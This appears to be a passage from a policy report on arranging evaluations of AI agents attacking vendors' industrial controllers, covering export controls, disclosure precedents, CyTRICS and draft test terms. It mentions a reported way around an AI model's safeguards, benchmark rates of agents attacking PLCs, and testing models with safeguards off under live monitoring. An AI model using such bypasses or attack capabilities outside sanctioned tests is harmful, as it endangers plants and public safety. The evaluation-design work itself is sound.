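Nuclear power has additional rules on secrecy and exports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts access to Safeguards Information, its term for detailed information about a plant's security measures. People generally need a work-related reason to see it, a fingerprint-based criminal-records check and a wider background check. An evaluator could put a few people through this process, but sending the material to an ordinary hosted model would be very hard to justify.

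The Commission also licenses exports of equipment specially designed for reactors. Separate Department of Energy rules cover nuclear technology and assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, and they also apply to foreign nationals working in the United States. These rules give general permission to send most reactor technology to listed countries, including France, Germany and Japan, subject to reporting requirements. Sending it to other countries requires specific approval, which can be slow.

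A standard programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs water-treatment pumps at a nuclear power station is still not nuclear equipment, so an evaluator can buy the same model and study it under the ordinary rules. However, the drawing that shows where the PLC sits in the station may be restricted. For a first test, a simulated reactor with ordinary controllers avoids most of these obstacles, though it leaves out the site details that an attacker would need.

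### The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models rather than to the equipment they might attack. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

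US officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown, citing public reports, adds that a US company had warned the government of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed the full hacking abilities an evaluator would want to measure.

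On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the control for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that let Anthropic give the model to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees without a licence. Anthropic described the organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls after 18 days. A statement by Lutnick in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* confirms that neither model needs a licence any longer.

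Lawfare calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department regularly sends confidential letters of this kind about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that those letters concern specific buyers. A ban on every foreign national was new.

Its legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown point to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The Harvard essay argues that a person who types a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's internal workings, so the developer has released no technology to them. The government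 could reply that foreign companies can use enough of a model's answers to train a copy of it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, and the department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving unsettled whether access to a model is an export.

The essay also discusses a narrower theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that matters more for tests on control systems. Under this theory, a particular answer from a model might be controlled technology even if access to the model is not an export. An explanation of a boiler would not qualify, but detailed instructions for a new exploit might. An evaluator that shares its transcripts abroad should therefore check the model's answers in them.

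### What this means for European and Japanese vendors

An evaluator might offer a vendor early access to a model in return for its equipment, but the June letters show that the US government can withdraw that access at short notice. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the first letter before it went out and that the law did not require them to.

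Vendors outside the United States were in the weakest position. A US utility on the approved list could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but a controller manufacturer in Germany or Japan could not unless it was also on the list. A US subsidiary would not fully solve the problem, because the first letter also covered foreign staff working in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of the people who use their AI tools.

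The German internet industry association eco warned that European companies could lose tools they need to find flaws in their own products. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) predicted that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to US models. Both come from industries that lose business when governments block access, but a vendor planning a year of tests has the same worry. In July, RUSI's *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’* (2026) asked whether the new controls would lead to an even more gradual release of models to selected users.

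Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the US government had still not published its framework for releasing advanced models, and that it was uncertain whether developers could share these models with foreign governments. This uncertainty affects AISI, which tests American models, and any Japanese or European institute that wants to do the same.

A vendor can partly protect itself in the contract. If the model becomes unavailable, the contract can require the evaluator to return the equipment or to finish the tests with an open-weight model that the vendor has approved in advance. The second option lets the tests continue, but the AI developer may not learn anything about its own model.

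### A German controller in a US laboratory

Suppose an evaluator in Chicago borrows an ordinary PLC from a German vendor. A French engineer with a temporary US visa sets up the experiment, and the agent runs on a closed US model.

Sending the PLC to Chicago is an export from the EU, but an ordinary controller normally needs no licence for this. Once it arrives, it is also subject to US export rules, which cover nearly everything in the country regardless of where it was made. Sending it back after the test is therefore a US export, which normally needs no licence either.

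The engineer can wire up the PLC and load programs onto it with the vendor's engineering software. If the vendor has also lent the firmware's source code to help explain failed attacks, showing it to the engineer may be a deemed export to France. That should need no licence if the code is for an ordinary PLC. The evaluator still has to know the code's export classification, because a licence could be required if the code contained controlled encryption or came from nuclear equipment.

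During the test, the agent reads manuals and fragments of the control program and sends them to the AI developer's servers. If the servers are in the United States, nothing is shipped abroad, but there could be another deemed export if a foreign employee of the developer reads the source code in a transcript. US rules exempt technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient. As with BCSI, this helps little because the text must be decrypted for the model to read it.

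The agent then finds a flaw and writes a working exploit. The evaluator can report the flaw and send the exploit to the vendor in Germany as vulnerability disclosure. If the engineer wants to take the exploit back to France for another experiment, the purpose is no longer repair, so the evaluator has to check whether the US exception for cybersecurity exports applies.

If the team had planned to use Mythos 5 in June 2026, access to the model would have been the main obstacle. From 12 June nobody in the laboratory could use it. From 26 June the evaluator could have resumed if it was on the approved list, and the French engineer could have taken part as the evaluator's employee. If the German vendor employed the engineer, the exemption would have applied only if the vendor was also on the list. Otherwise, the engineer could have continued to work on the PLC but not with the model attacking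 it.

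## Reputation and the publication of flaws

A vendor may refuse a test that the licence, the insurance and export law all allow, because the results could be published with its name attached. If an AI agent takes over a borrowed PLC, the evaluator's report may name the product, and the vendor's customers, its competitors and people planning attacks can all read it.

Makers of ordinary software run this risk too, but they can often get a fix to most customers within days. A waterworks may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a PLC, and it has reason to be careful even then. *Control System Security Assessments* (Edwards and Stauffer, 2008), a talk to Siemens customers, lists an incident at the Hatch nuclear power station in which new software led a safety system to shut down the plant, and another in which a virus fix erased licence keys. A Siemens laboratory checked Microsoft's security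 patches for compatibility with the company's control system, which made patching safer but added a step. A published attack can therefore remain useful for months or years after the vendor has written the fix.

### Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory

The best-known precedent began in 2008, when Siemens, under a DHS programme, asked Idaho National Laboratory to look for weaknesses in PCS 7, its system for running whole plants. Edwards worked at the laboratory, and Stauffer, the marketing manager for PCS 7, led the assessment for Siemens.

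Edwards and Stauffer said Siemens wanted to use the test to check and improve its security design, train its security staff and help customers comply with new government rules for chemical plants. No recognised body could yet certify the security of a control system, so a government laboratory's assessment was probably the nearest thing to a certificate.

Siemens shipped a complete test system from Germany to Idaho in May. The plan was to attack it from 1 July to 15 September and deliver a final report to Siemens in November. Siemens then had six months to report on what it had done about the findings. The seven targets included the operator's workstation and the computer that holds the engineering software. One goal was to change the plant's configuration without anyone noticing.

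In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges through their Siemens controllers. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), published in the *New York Times*, reported that Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona had been a testing ground for the worm. It also described Siemens' work with the Idaho laboratory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NY Times*, DHS had briefed US officials on the Idaho findings, and the article implied that Israel used that briefing to develop Stuxnet. Keizer (2011) reported in April that an Iranian official had blamed the United States and Israel for the worm. Iran also implicated Siemens.

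The evidence that the Idaho test contributed to Stuxnet is weak. The *Times* relied on confidential sources, and it implied the connection but did not document a transfer. An early version of the worm was already circulating in late 2007, so the test cannot have started the project, although it could have helped with a later version. The test's goal of changing a configuration unnoticed resembles what Stuxnet did, but any competent tester would have chosen that goal. Siemens had also explained its defensive reasons for the test to a room of customers two years before the worm was discovered.

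The accusation was bad for Siemens whether or not it was true. Keeping the detailed report private did not help, because outsiders could not check what the laboratory had found or who had seen the findings. A vendor that lends equipment to a government evaluator such as AISI can reasonably ask for a written list of the agencies that will receive the findings.

### Dillon Beresford's withdrawn talk

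In May 2011 Dillon Beresford and Brian Meixell were due to speak about weaknesses in Siemens controllers at TakeDownCon, a security conference in Dallas. eWeek's *Siemens, DHS Ask Researcher to Cancel SCADA Vulnerabilities Talk* (2011) reports that they cancelled at the last minute. (SCADA systems supervise industrial equipment remotely.) Beresford worked at NSS Labs, the testing company that CrowdStrike later sued.

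Beresford had been discussing the flaws with Siemens and ICS-CERT, the US government team that handled flaws in industrial control systems. He withdrew his talk because of the possible risk to human life, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011). Accounts differ on how freely he decided. Schneier on Security's *New Siemens SCADA Vulnerabilities Kept Secret* attributes the withdrawal to pressure from the US Department of Homeland Security, but Beresford said the department "in no way tried to censor the presentation". Dale Peterson, a control-security consultant, repeats that quotation in *SCADA Security Vulnerability* (2011). He was sceptical for a different reason, finding it hard to believe that Beresford had not understood earlier how serious the flaws were.

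Siemens played down the findings, saying that Beresford had worked under special laboratory conditions. Beresford replied that the laboratory was his own apartment. Vendors could make the same objection to an AI test, sometimes with good reason. Zhou and colleagues, for example, deliberately left their controllers open to changes. An evaluator can address the objection by agreeing on the PLC's settings with the vendor before the test and publishing them with the result.

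On 10 June, just over three weeks after the cancelled talk, Siemens released a patch for some of the flaws. ICS-CERT's *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 PLC Vulnerabilities* (2011) confirmed that the patch worked and that the flaws could let an attacker on the plant's network send unauthorised commands to the controller. Work on the remaining flaws continued.

Beresford had reported the flaws to ICS-CERT only that May, so Siemens had at most 17 days before the planned talk. That is very little time to repair a controller, and delaying the talk let Siemens finish some of the repairs before the details came out. But Siemens may not have moved so quickly if no public talk had been planned. An agreed publication date would give a vendor time for repairs while keeping some of the pressure to make them.

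### What happens to the share price

A vendor's managers may fear that a published flaw will hurt the company's share price. Researchers test for this effect with event studies, which compare the price after an announcement with an estimate of what it would have been without the announcement. Telang and Wattal found that software vendors lost an average of about 0.6 per cent of their value after a flaw became public, while Hovav and D'Arcy found no significant negative reaction. Anwar, Khormali and colleagues summarise both results and add a study of their own in *Understanding the Hidden Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*.

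Researchers started with flaws disclosed in 2016, kept 2,849 severe ones and matched them to companies with suitable share-price data. They used a neural network trained on each company's past prices to predict what the price would have been without the disclosure, then compared the prediction with the actual price over three days. Three of the companies are large makers of control equipment.

| Vendor | Severe flaws | First day | Second day | Third day |
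|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 7 | −1.56% | −1.87% | −1.79% |
| Siemens | 14 | +0.51% | +0.83% | +0.32% |
| Rockwell | 5 | +1.47% | −0.87% | +0.06% |

Only Schneider's figures suggest a loss, and even those are doubtful. For the first day, Anwar and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of −2.95 to −0.17 per cent, which excludes zero. But their formula is meant for large samples, and they had only seven flaws. The usual correction for small samples widens the interval to about −3.3 to +0.2 per cent, so chance could explain the fall.

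Across the study, share prices fell for 17 of 36 vendors, which is close to what chance would produce. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that other news may have moved the prices and that their results show correlation, not cause. They also took four cases from the press and found that prices fell in almost every one. But those cases involved stolen or exposed data at Equifax, Dow Jones, Alteryx and Viacom, not flaws in products the companies sold.

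In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues studied how reported incidents from 2012 to 2022 affected share prices. Prices swing more around an incident, and the returns of different companies tend to move together, both of which can make an effect look more certain than it is. After adjusting for these problems, they found no statistically significant effect across the market. The study covered cyber incidents rather than product flaws, so it is a caution about method more than direct evidence on control vendors.

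Fear of a fall in the share price is therefore a weak reason to refuse a test. Loss of customers is a more plausible harm, but it would not show up in these studies. Siemens could lose a contract to supply a city's water plants without visibly affecting its share price, and Anwar and colleagues did not measure whether customers switched to another vendor.

### When the attacker is a model

A story about an AI test will probably focus on the model, but readers can still put much of the blame on a controller it names. Zhou and colleagues name the four PLCs in PLCBench, and readers could easily mistake their results for a ranking of the makers. Agents read valid data from the Siemens S7-300 in all 60 runs and from the Schneider M241 in 58, but from the Beckhoff CX2030 and the Mitsubishi R08CPU in only 12 each. A buyer who glanced at these numbers might conclude that the Siemens controller was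 five times easier to attack than the Beckhoff or the Mitsubishi.

That would be a mistake, because the gap may reflect the protocol rather than the PLC. Zhou and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar interface slows an agent down but does not control access. GPT 5.5, the strongest model, caused sustained harm in nine of its 12 runs on the Beckhoff controller and six of 12 on the Mitsubishi. The low overall figure that a Beckhoff salesperson might advertise therefore depends on the weakness of the other models.

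Siemens also has little to repair, because the agents in the test used documented functions. A vendor can announce a programming error and its patch together, but when a PLC accepts commands from any computer that can reach it, the remedy may be a new design or a change at each plant. Zhou and colleagues suggest restricting which computers can connect, checking commands against the current state of the process, and adding safety mechanisms that don't depend on values an attacker can change. Most of that work falls to asset owners and integrators, so the vendor can't promise when its customers will be safe.

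A programming error usually makes news once. But an evaluator that keeps the same PLC as a fixed target may publish a new score for every major model, and the vendor's name could return to the news each time although the product hasn't changed. A vendor that agrees to one test should ask whether it is also agreeing to tests of later models.

Each published flaw may attract less attention as the number of disclosures grows. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reported in May that disclosures had risen by up to 500 per cent at some vendors as AI became better at finding flaws. Reports across GitHub, a site where programmers share code, quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days. Most of that software is unrelated to control equipment, but if the same thing happens there, each flaw will stand out less and the vendor's repair team will have less time for it.

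### Whether to name the product

An evaluator can publish the product's name, disguise it, hold back details for a time, or report only combined scores. The right choice depends on who has to act on the result.

A combined score may be enough for an AI developer deciding whether a model needs more safeguards, but it is much less useful to a plant operator. If Zhou and colleagues had published only their overall success rate of 31 per cent, readers would not have known that agents rarely got any data from two of the four controllers.

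The Idaho programme pooled its general findings. For example, Edwards and Stauffer told their audience, without naming the systems, that default vendor passwords were still in use and that on some systems nobody could change them. An engineer in the audience would have learned that the problem was common, but not whether it affected the equipment at their own plant.

Calling the products "Controller A" and "Controller B" preserves the comparison between them, but readers can often still identify them. Three of the four PLCs in PLCBench used protocols closely associated with their makers, so any specialist could identify them from the protocol's name. Only the Schneider PLC used Modbus, which is widely supported. Zhou and colleagues would have had to omit the protocols to hide the other three, which would also have removed the most likely explanation for why the agents did so much worse on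 two of the controllers.

Delaying publication of a flaw's details works best when a patch is on the way. ICS-CERT's alert about the S7-1200 named the product and described the danger in general terms while repairs were under way, which gave owners a reason to restrict access to the controller. If a weakness is part of the design, a patch may never come, so the delay needs a fixed end date.

Zhou and colleagues chose to name the products but permanently withhold working attack scripts and the exact sequences of commands that succeeded, which someone could replay. They plan to release the benchmark program, the process models, the result of each run and edited timelines. Other researchers will be able to recompute the scores and repeat the experiment on a software controller, but they will need more than the release to repeat the runs on real hardware. Tests on the software controller do not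 show which AI models struggle with less common protocols.

For most tests of an AI model, the evaluator could publish the model's combined scores and give each controller's results to its vendor and the asset owners who use it. The evaluator should name the product publicly when owners can do something to protect themselves, even if that is only disconnecting the controller from the office network. The vendor and the evaluator need to agree on the rules for naming products before the test, because if the vendor can choose anonymity after seeing the results, readers will mostly see the names of products that did well.

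### The case for openness

Some vendors may gain from being open about flaws. Siemens presented the Idaho test as a point in its favour at its 2008 customer conference, before the final report was due. It acknowledged in the talk that parts of the PCS 7 documentation were inconsistent, that it needed to make the recommended security settings easier to apply, and that the engineering station held "the keys to the kingdom". A marketing manager gave the talk, so Siemens evidently thought customers would respect this candour.

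Anwar and colleagues write that users prefer vendors that prioritize defects, fix them and tell their customers, but they did not test this claim. They found that Siemens shares did not fall on average after 14 severe flaws were disclosed, which shows at most that investors tolerated disclosure. They also mention Yahoo and Uber, which kept security breaches quiet. Both later paid penalties for doing so, though neither sells control equipment.

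Buyers can also punish openness by mistake if they judge vendors by the number of flaws reported. Siemens had nearly three times as many severe flaws in the 2016 sample as Rockwell, but its products weren't necessarily worse. Siemens sells a very wide range of them, and a company that invites testers will usually have more flaws to report than one that turns them away. An asset owner comparing vendors would learn more from how quickly each one repairs reported flaws.

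A vendor can keep its name out of one evaluator's report by refusing to cooperate, but attacks on its equipment can still put it in the news, as the August attacks on Siemens controllers showed.

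## Agreements that have opened equipment to testers

Six companies have agreed to let US government laboratories look for flaws in their control equipment through Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS), a voluntary programme of the US Department of Energy. CyTRICS tests products rather than AI models, but it had to solve several problems that AI evaluators also face, such as how to get a vendor's equipment and what to do with the flaws it finds.

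### CyTRICS step by step

The programme's staff first decide what to test by scoring components on their effect on operations, how widely the industry uses them and other technical characteristics, according to the Department of Energy fact sheet *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)*. They also weight the score for national security. Utilities can influence the choice too. The department asks them which equipment they use, what it does and how they configure and protect it, according to its 2026 slides, *Energy Cyber Sense (ECS)*. An AI evaluator could rank equipment in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues tested the four PLCs they owned, which may not be the ones whose failure would do the most harm.

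Vendors and asset owners then sign a standard agreement, which sets the scope of the testing and a process for disclosing flaws. This saves each new partner a long negotiation. The same slides show how slow it can be to deal with vendors one at a time. Southern Company, a US utility, tried to collect lists of the parts inside every device in one substation. It needed 38 lists from 17 vendors, but 60 per cent of the vendors could not provide them. Getting the lists took 60 days and dozens of meetings, and several were out of date.

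After signing, the partner supplies the equipment. Schneider Electric, the first vendor to join, provided both hardware and software. A vendor that signs also has a say in the scope of the testing. The department can buy high-risk components itself, so a vendor cannot keep them out of the laboratory by refusing to sign.

Six national laboratories share the testing. They look for flaws in each product's hardware, software and firmware, list its parts, and follow one procedure so that their results are comparable. Testers also draw on classified intelligence about attackers, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). A university could not use such intelligence, and a vendor's own laboratory usually could not.

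The vendor receives a report on its product and works on a remedy. The Department of Energy also alerts companies that use the affected components, according to its *DOE CESER Partners with Schneider Electric to Strengthen Energy Sector Cybersecurity* (2020). Utilities can get advice on protecting themselves while they wait for a patch.

Idaho National Laboratory, one of the testing laboratories, also helps the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclose flaws from many sources. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes how staff search public identifiers and old cases to check whether a flaw is new, then open a case, and an analyst puts the finder in touch with the vendor. The novelty check would also be useful in an AI test, because an agent that breaks into a PLC through an already public flaw may have learned of the flaw from its training data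 rather than discovered it.

The last step is a shared database of the parts lists. Many vendors build the same third-party software into their products, so one flaw can affect devices from different brands. Staff can use the database to find which products contain the faulty part without asking every vendor.

### Partners and published flaws

Schneider Electric signed on to the Department of Energy's CyTRICS program in September 2020. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes protective relays for the grid, announced in March 2021 that it had joined (*SEL Partners with DOE CyTRICS Program to Aid Supply Chain Security*, 2021). Hitachi ABB Power Grids, now Hitachi Energy, followed in April 2021. According to the department's *CyTRICS Highlights*, GE Gas Power joined in May 2023, and Westinghouse and Rockwell Automation joined in February 2024. Westinghouse was the first supplier of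 nuclear control systems to take part. Siemens, which sent a whole control system to Idaho in 2008, is not among the six.

Rockwell's chief product security officer, Tony Baker, said that the collaboration would help to "affirm our commitment to transparency" (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Rockwell's standard contract forbids most reverse engineering, so the collaboration suggests that a vendor with strict terms may still make an exception for testers it trusts.

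CISA's *Hitachi Energy Relion 670/650/SAM600-IO (Update A)* credits a CyTRICS researcher at Idaho National Laboratory with finding a flaw in a family of relays made by Hitachi, one of the partners. During start-up, the relays briefly loaded an old version of their operating system before the full firmware started. The old version had known weaknesses that might have let an attacker run their own code. CISA rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity but judged it hard to exploit, and knew of no attacks that used it.

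Hitachi disclosed the flaw on 4 November 2021, about six months after it joined, and thanked the researcher by name, as GCVE's *CVE-2021-35535* (2021) records. CISA revised its advisory in May 2025, changing the list of affected versions and the recommended actions. A vendor may therefore have to keep working on a flaw for years after a test, so a test agreement should name someone who can still answer questions years later.

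A software imitation of the relay would probably start up without the old operating system, so no AI agent could find this flaw by attacking the imitation.

In a second case, CyTRICS and three private security companies reported nine weaknesses in GE's protective relays to GE. CISA's *GE UR family* describes the weaknesses, one of them rated 9.8, but does not identify who found which. CISA's *GE UR Family (Update A)* (2021) dates the advisory to 16 March 2021, more than two years before GE Gas Power signed an agreement, so CyTRICS can evidently find flaws in a vendor's products without one.

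According to PortSwigger's *Universal Relay devices are used to simplify power management*, one of the three companies, Verve Industrial, had sent its findings to GE in July 2020. About five months later, on 24 December, GE released firmware that fixed all the flaws. Customers then had 82 days to install it before CISA published the details.

### What CyTRICS keeps confidential

Public descriptions of the standard agreement leave out who owns the findings, how long a vendor has to repair a flaw, who pays for a broken relay and when the laboratory returns the equipment. The reports to vendors, the parts lists and the intelligence behind the tests are not public either. CISA's advisories cover only published flaws, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how many products did well in testing.

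Much of this secrecy has a legal basis in a 2021 law (U.S. Code, *Title 42*) that established Energy Cyber Sense, the wider programme that includes CyTRICS. The law exempts information from public-records requests if the Secretary of Energy reasonably foresees that its release could harm the energy sector's security. The exemption also applies to states and cities. A private evaluator can promise a vendor secrecy by contract but cannot offer this exemption.

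The law creates no right to sue the federal government over a test. It requires the department to review tested products every two years. These reviews are a partial precedent for testing newer AI models on the same controller, although their purpose under the law is to find out how products withstand new threats.

CyTRICS is still running. In December 2025 the Department of Energy's *CESER Strengthens Energy Sector Cybersecurity Through Expanded GE Vernova Collaboration* (2025) reported six participating organisations and announced more work with GE Vernova, the parent of GE Gas Power. The department had asked Congress for $20 million for supply-chain testing and related work in the 2026 financial year, down from $29 million for the same budget line in 2025. Congress then gave the responsible office more in total than the department had requested, so CyTRICS may have received more too.

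The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027, the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, proposes testing 10 per cent more systems each year. It also proposes new partnerships with vendors, asset owners and universities, and more tests of equipment from the oil, gas and nuclear industries.

The same office is developing a programme called AI-FORTS, which SecurityWeek reports will use AI to improve the tools for supply-chain testing. According to the budget request, the programme will also study how attackers use AI, which is closer to a capability test. Equipment that a vendor has lent to CyTRICS could in principle be used for both kinds of testing, but the vendor agreed to a search for flaws in its product, so testers should ask again before an AI model attacks it.

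### Three other designs

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, borrows vendors' products to show how companies can use them to defend their systems. It announces a project, invites vendors to contribute products, and publishes a free guide to the finished design. Participating vendors sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which can cover equipment loans. NIST describes these agreements as flexible about what each side contributes, who gets the intellectual property, and how confidential information and results are protected.

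The legal definition in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, facilities and equipment to such an agreement, but not to give its partner money. A small waterworks that needs payment for its engineer's time would therefore need another contract. Vendors have less to fear from these projects than from an attack test, because the guide shows their products working as defences, so their willingness to take part is weak evidence that they would lend a PLC to an AI evaluator.

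An agreement for a NIST consortium on food testing states that NIST does not endorse any of the partners' products. The same statement would be worth including in an AI evaluator's agreements, so that a vendor whose PLC proved hard to attack could not advertise the result as a certificate.

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying unreported flaws. The organiser publishes a list of targets with a prize for each, and a vendor may lend a target. Contestants who break in with a previously unknown flaw win the prize and hand over the details, which the organiser passes to the vendor. The contestants must keep the details secret until the vendor has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. The first Pwn2Own for industrial products took place in Miami in January 2020, and its targets were programs, such as operator screens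 and engineering software, rather than PLCs.

A contest gives skilled people a reason to report flaws they might otherwise keep secret or sell elsewhere. Its results cannot show how often an AI model succeeds, because people who fail in private never enter and their attempts go uncounted. Prizes for new flaws would also miss agents that don't need to exploit a flaw, like those in PLCBench.

The Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator tests defences and gives the energy industry a large say in the work. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator Program to Modernize the Grid* (2021) describes an industry-led steering committee that would share the costs and set the strategy with a federal advisory board. Security companies join in groups and test their products at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies.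 The laboratory's test range connects simulations to more than 20 megawatts of real energy equipment.

This design could suit asset owners that want to know whether a defence stops AI agents. An evaluator could run the same agent on the same simulated plant with and without the defence. The utilities paying for the test would influence which questions the evaluator asks. The department's 2026 slides on Energy Cyber Sense do not include the Accelerator in the portfolio, so its current status is unclear.

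| | Who chooses the target | Who pays | Who owns the findings | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyTRICS | The department, with advice from industry | The department; partners supply equipment | Not stated publicly | The vendor and CISA publish flaws; most other results stay confidential |
| Center of Excellence | NIST sets the project; vendors offer products | Both sides contribute, but NIST gives partners no money | Set by the agreement | NIST publishes a guide; the agreement can protect confidential material |
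| Pwn2Own | The organiser, sometimes with a vendor | The organiser and any sponsors | The organiser, which buys them with the prize | The organiser, vendor and contestant, after a repair or deadline |
| Accelerator | Industry and the department set priorities | Industry and the department | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |

None of the four agreements guarantees an independent tester the right to publish a complete set of results, including failures. Testers of AI capabilities need that right because a success rate means little if a partner can remove some of the runs.

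### Terms for an AI capability test

In the draft below, a vendor lends an evaluator three identical PLCs and its engineering software for two years. The AI developer also signs, because it controls the model and receives whatever the agent reads. Any integrator that holds the key to a control program has to sign too. The periods and quantities are suggestions, and a lawyer would need to adapt the text to the country and the equipment.

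| Term | Draft in plain words | In use or new |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator measures how well AI models can attack the listed PLCs. It may add newer models during the loan. | CyTRICS agreements set a scope. Testing a series of models is new. |
| Isolation | The test network has no link to a working plant. Its only outside connection carries traffic to and from the model. The evaluator checks this before each series of runs, and a live monitor stops any run that leaves the test. | New for AI, though Anthropic already asks most of this of outside evaluators. |
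| Permission to attack | The vendor allows the evaluator and its agents to attack the listed PLCs and bypass their protections, whatever the standard licence says. Permission covers nothing else, including the vendor's online services. | Human researchers already get such permission. Naming AI agents is new. |
| Model access | The developer provides the named models with the agreed safeguards off. If it withdraws one, the evaluator may use an open-weight model that the vendor has approved. | New. |
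| Data handling | Only named people see the vendor's files, and a list shows which files an agent may read. The developer keeps the transcripts encrypted for two years and never trains a model on them. | Confidentiality terms are in use. Rules on what a model reads and learns are new. |
| Damage | The vendor accepts the loss of one PLC, and the evaluator pays for any others. The evaluator covers and insures damage outside the test network. | Equipment loans are in use. Cover for an agent that leaves the test is new. |
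| Disclosure times | The evaluator reports a new flaw within two working days. It may publish the details 180 days later, or 60 days after a repair if that is sooner. | In use, with various deadlines. |
| Publication right | The evaluator may publish all scores after giving the vendor 30 days to comment. The vendor may ask for the removal of confidential details, but not of a score. | Open research at national laboratories has a similar rule. Applying it to AI scores is new. |
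| Return of equipment | The evaluator keeps the PLCs and their original firmware until the loan ends. If the vendor wants them back early, the evaluator may buy them instead. | Returning a loan is ordinary. Keeping a flawed version for later models is new. |

The permission has to name AI agents because a vendor could otherwise argue that it had authorised only the evaluator's staff. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, issued by CISA and four partner bodies in July 2026, is a useful starting point. TechInformed reports that it treats legal authorisation as one step in handling a researcher's report. If the test is meant to show what an agent can do from an engineer's workstation, the workstation and its software belong on the list of targets with the PLC.

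It is easier to agree on how to handle damage when the vendor lends spare units. With three units, the evaluator can lose one, as Forescout did, keep another running, and set the third aside to check that the others have not changed. The vendor can limit its loss by lending old stock, as long as plants still use the same model.

The 180-day deadline is a compromise. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of CERT/CC, a US body that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, normally sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though CERT/CC can agree on another date with the vendor. In the GE case, 45 days would have ended by mid-September 2020, more than three months before the repair. The draft's deadline would have fallen between 28 December 2020 and 27 January 2021, depending on the day in July when GE received the report, leaving customers between four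 days and five weeks to install the new firmware. Many plants need longer, so the parties might allow one extension when a repair arrives late.

A vendor and an evaluator could name a coordinator in advance, such as CISA, to settle any disagreement about an extension. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) reports that the July guidance suggests CISA as a supplement to a vendor's own disclosure programme. The coordinator should have no role in scoring.

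These deadlines apply only to the details of a flaw, so the evaluator can give the AI developer the scores at once. The developer may have to decide within weeks whether a model needs more safeguards. An attacker could not learn how to repeat the attack from a statement that an agent held a simulated tank in a harmful state in 20 of 48 runs. The parties should still decide before the first run whether the published scores will name the PLC.

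US national laboratories offer a precedent for the publication right. *Sample Agreements*, an archived page about an Energy Department laboratory's contracts, describes two kinds of user. One agrees to publish the results and may bring confidential data or software, as long as the results are not confidential. The other keeps the results private and pays the full cost of the work. An AI evaluator could offer vendors the same choice. A vendor that wanted a private test would pay for it, and the evaluator would exclude those runs from its published success rates.

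Vendors will probably object most to the last term. A PLC with a known flaw would stay in someone else's laboratory for up to two years, and each new AI model might attack it more successfully. The evaluator can offer to test the repaired firmware too, which would show the vendor whether the repair stops newer models. The evaluator should still insist on its right to buy the equipment, because otherwise a vendor could end a series of tests after the first bad result. CyTRICS has a similar safeguard, since the department has the power to buy components.

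## Programmes linking AI developers with vendors and utilities

In return for help from vendors and utilities, AI developers can offer them access to models that the public cannot use. Several programmes have brought these groups together since 2025. Nearly all use the models to find and repair flaws, and very little of the published work measures how well a model can attack a plant.

### A model water plant

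In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a model water treatment plant. Security teams recreate attacks to check whether their defences would stop them. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that defenders usually receive only a written description of an attack. Turning that description into an attack they can run can take programmers weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

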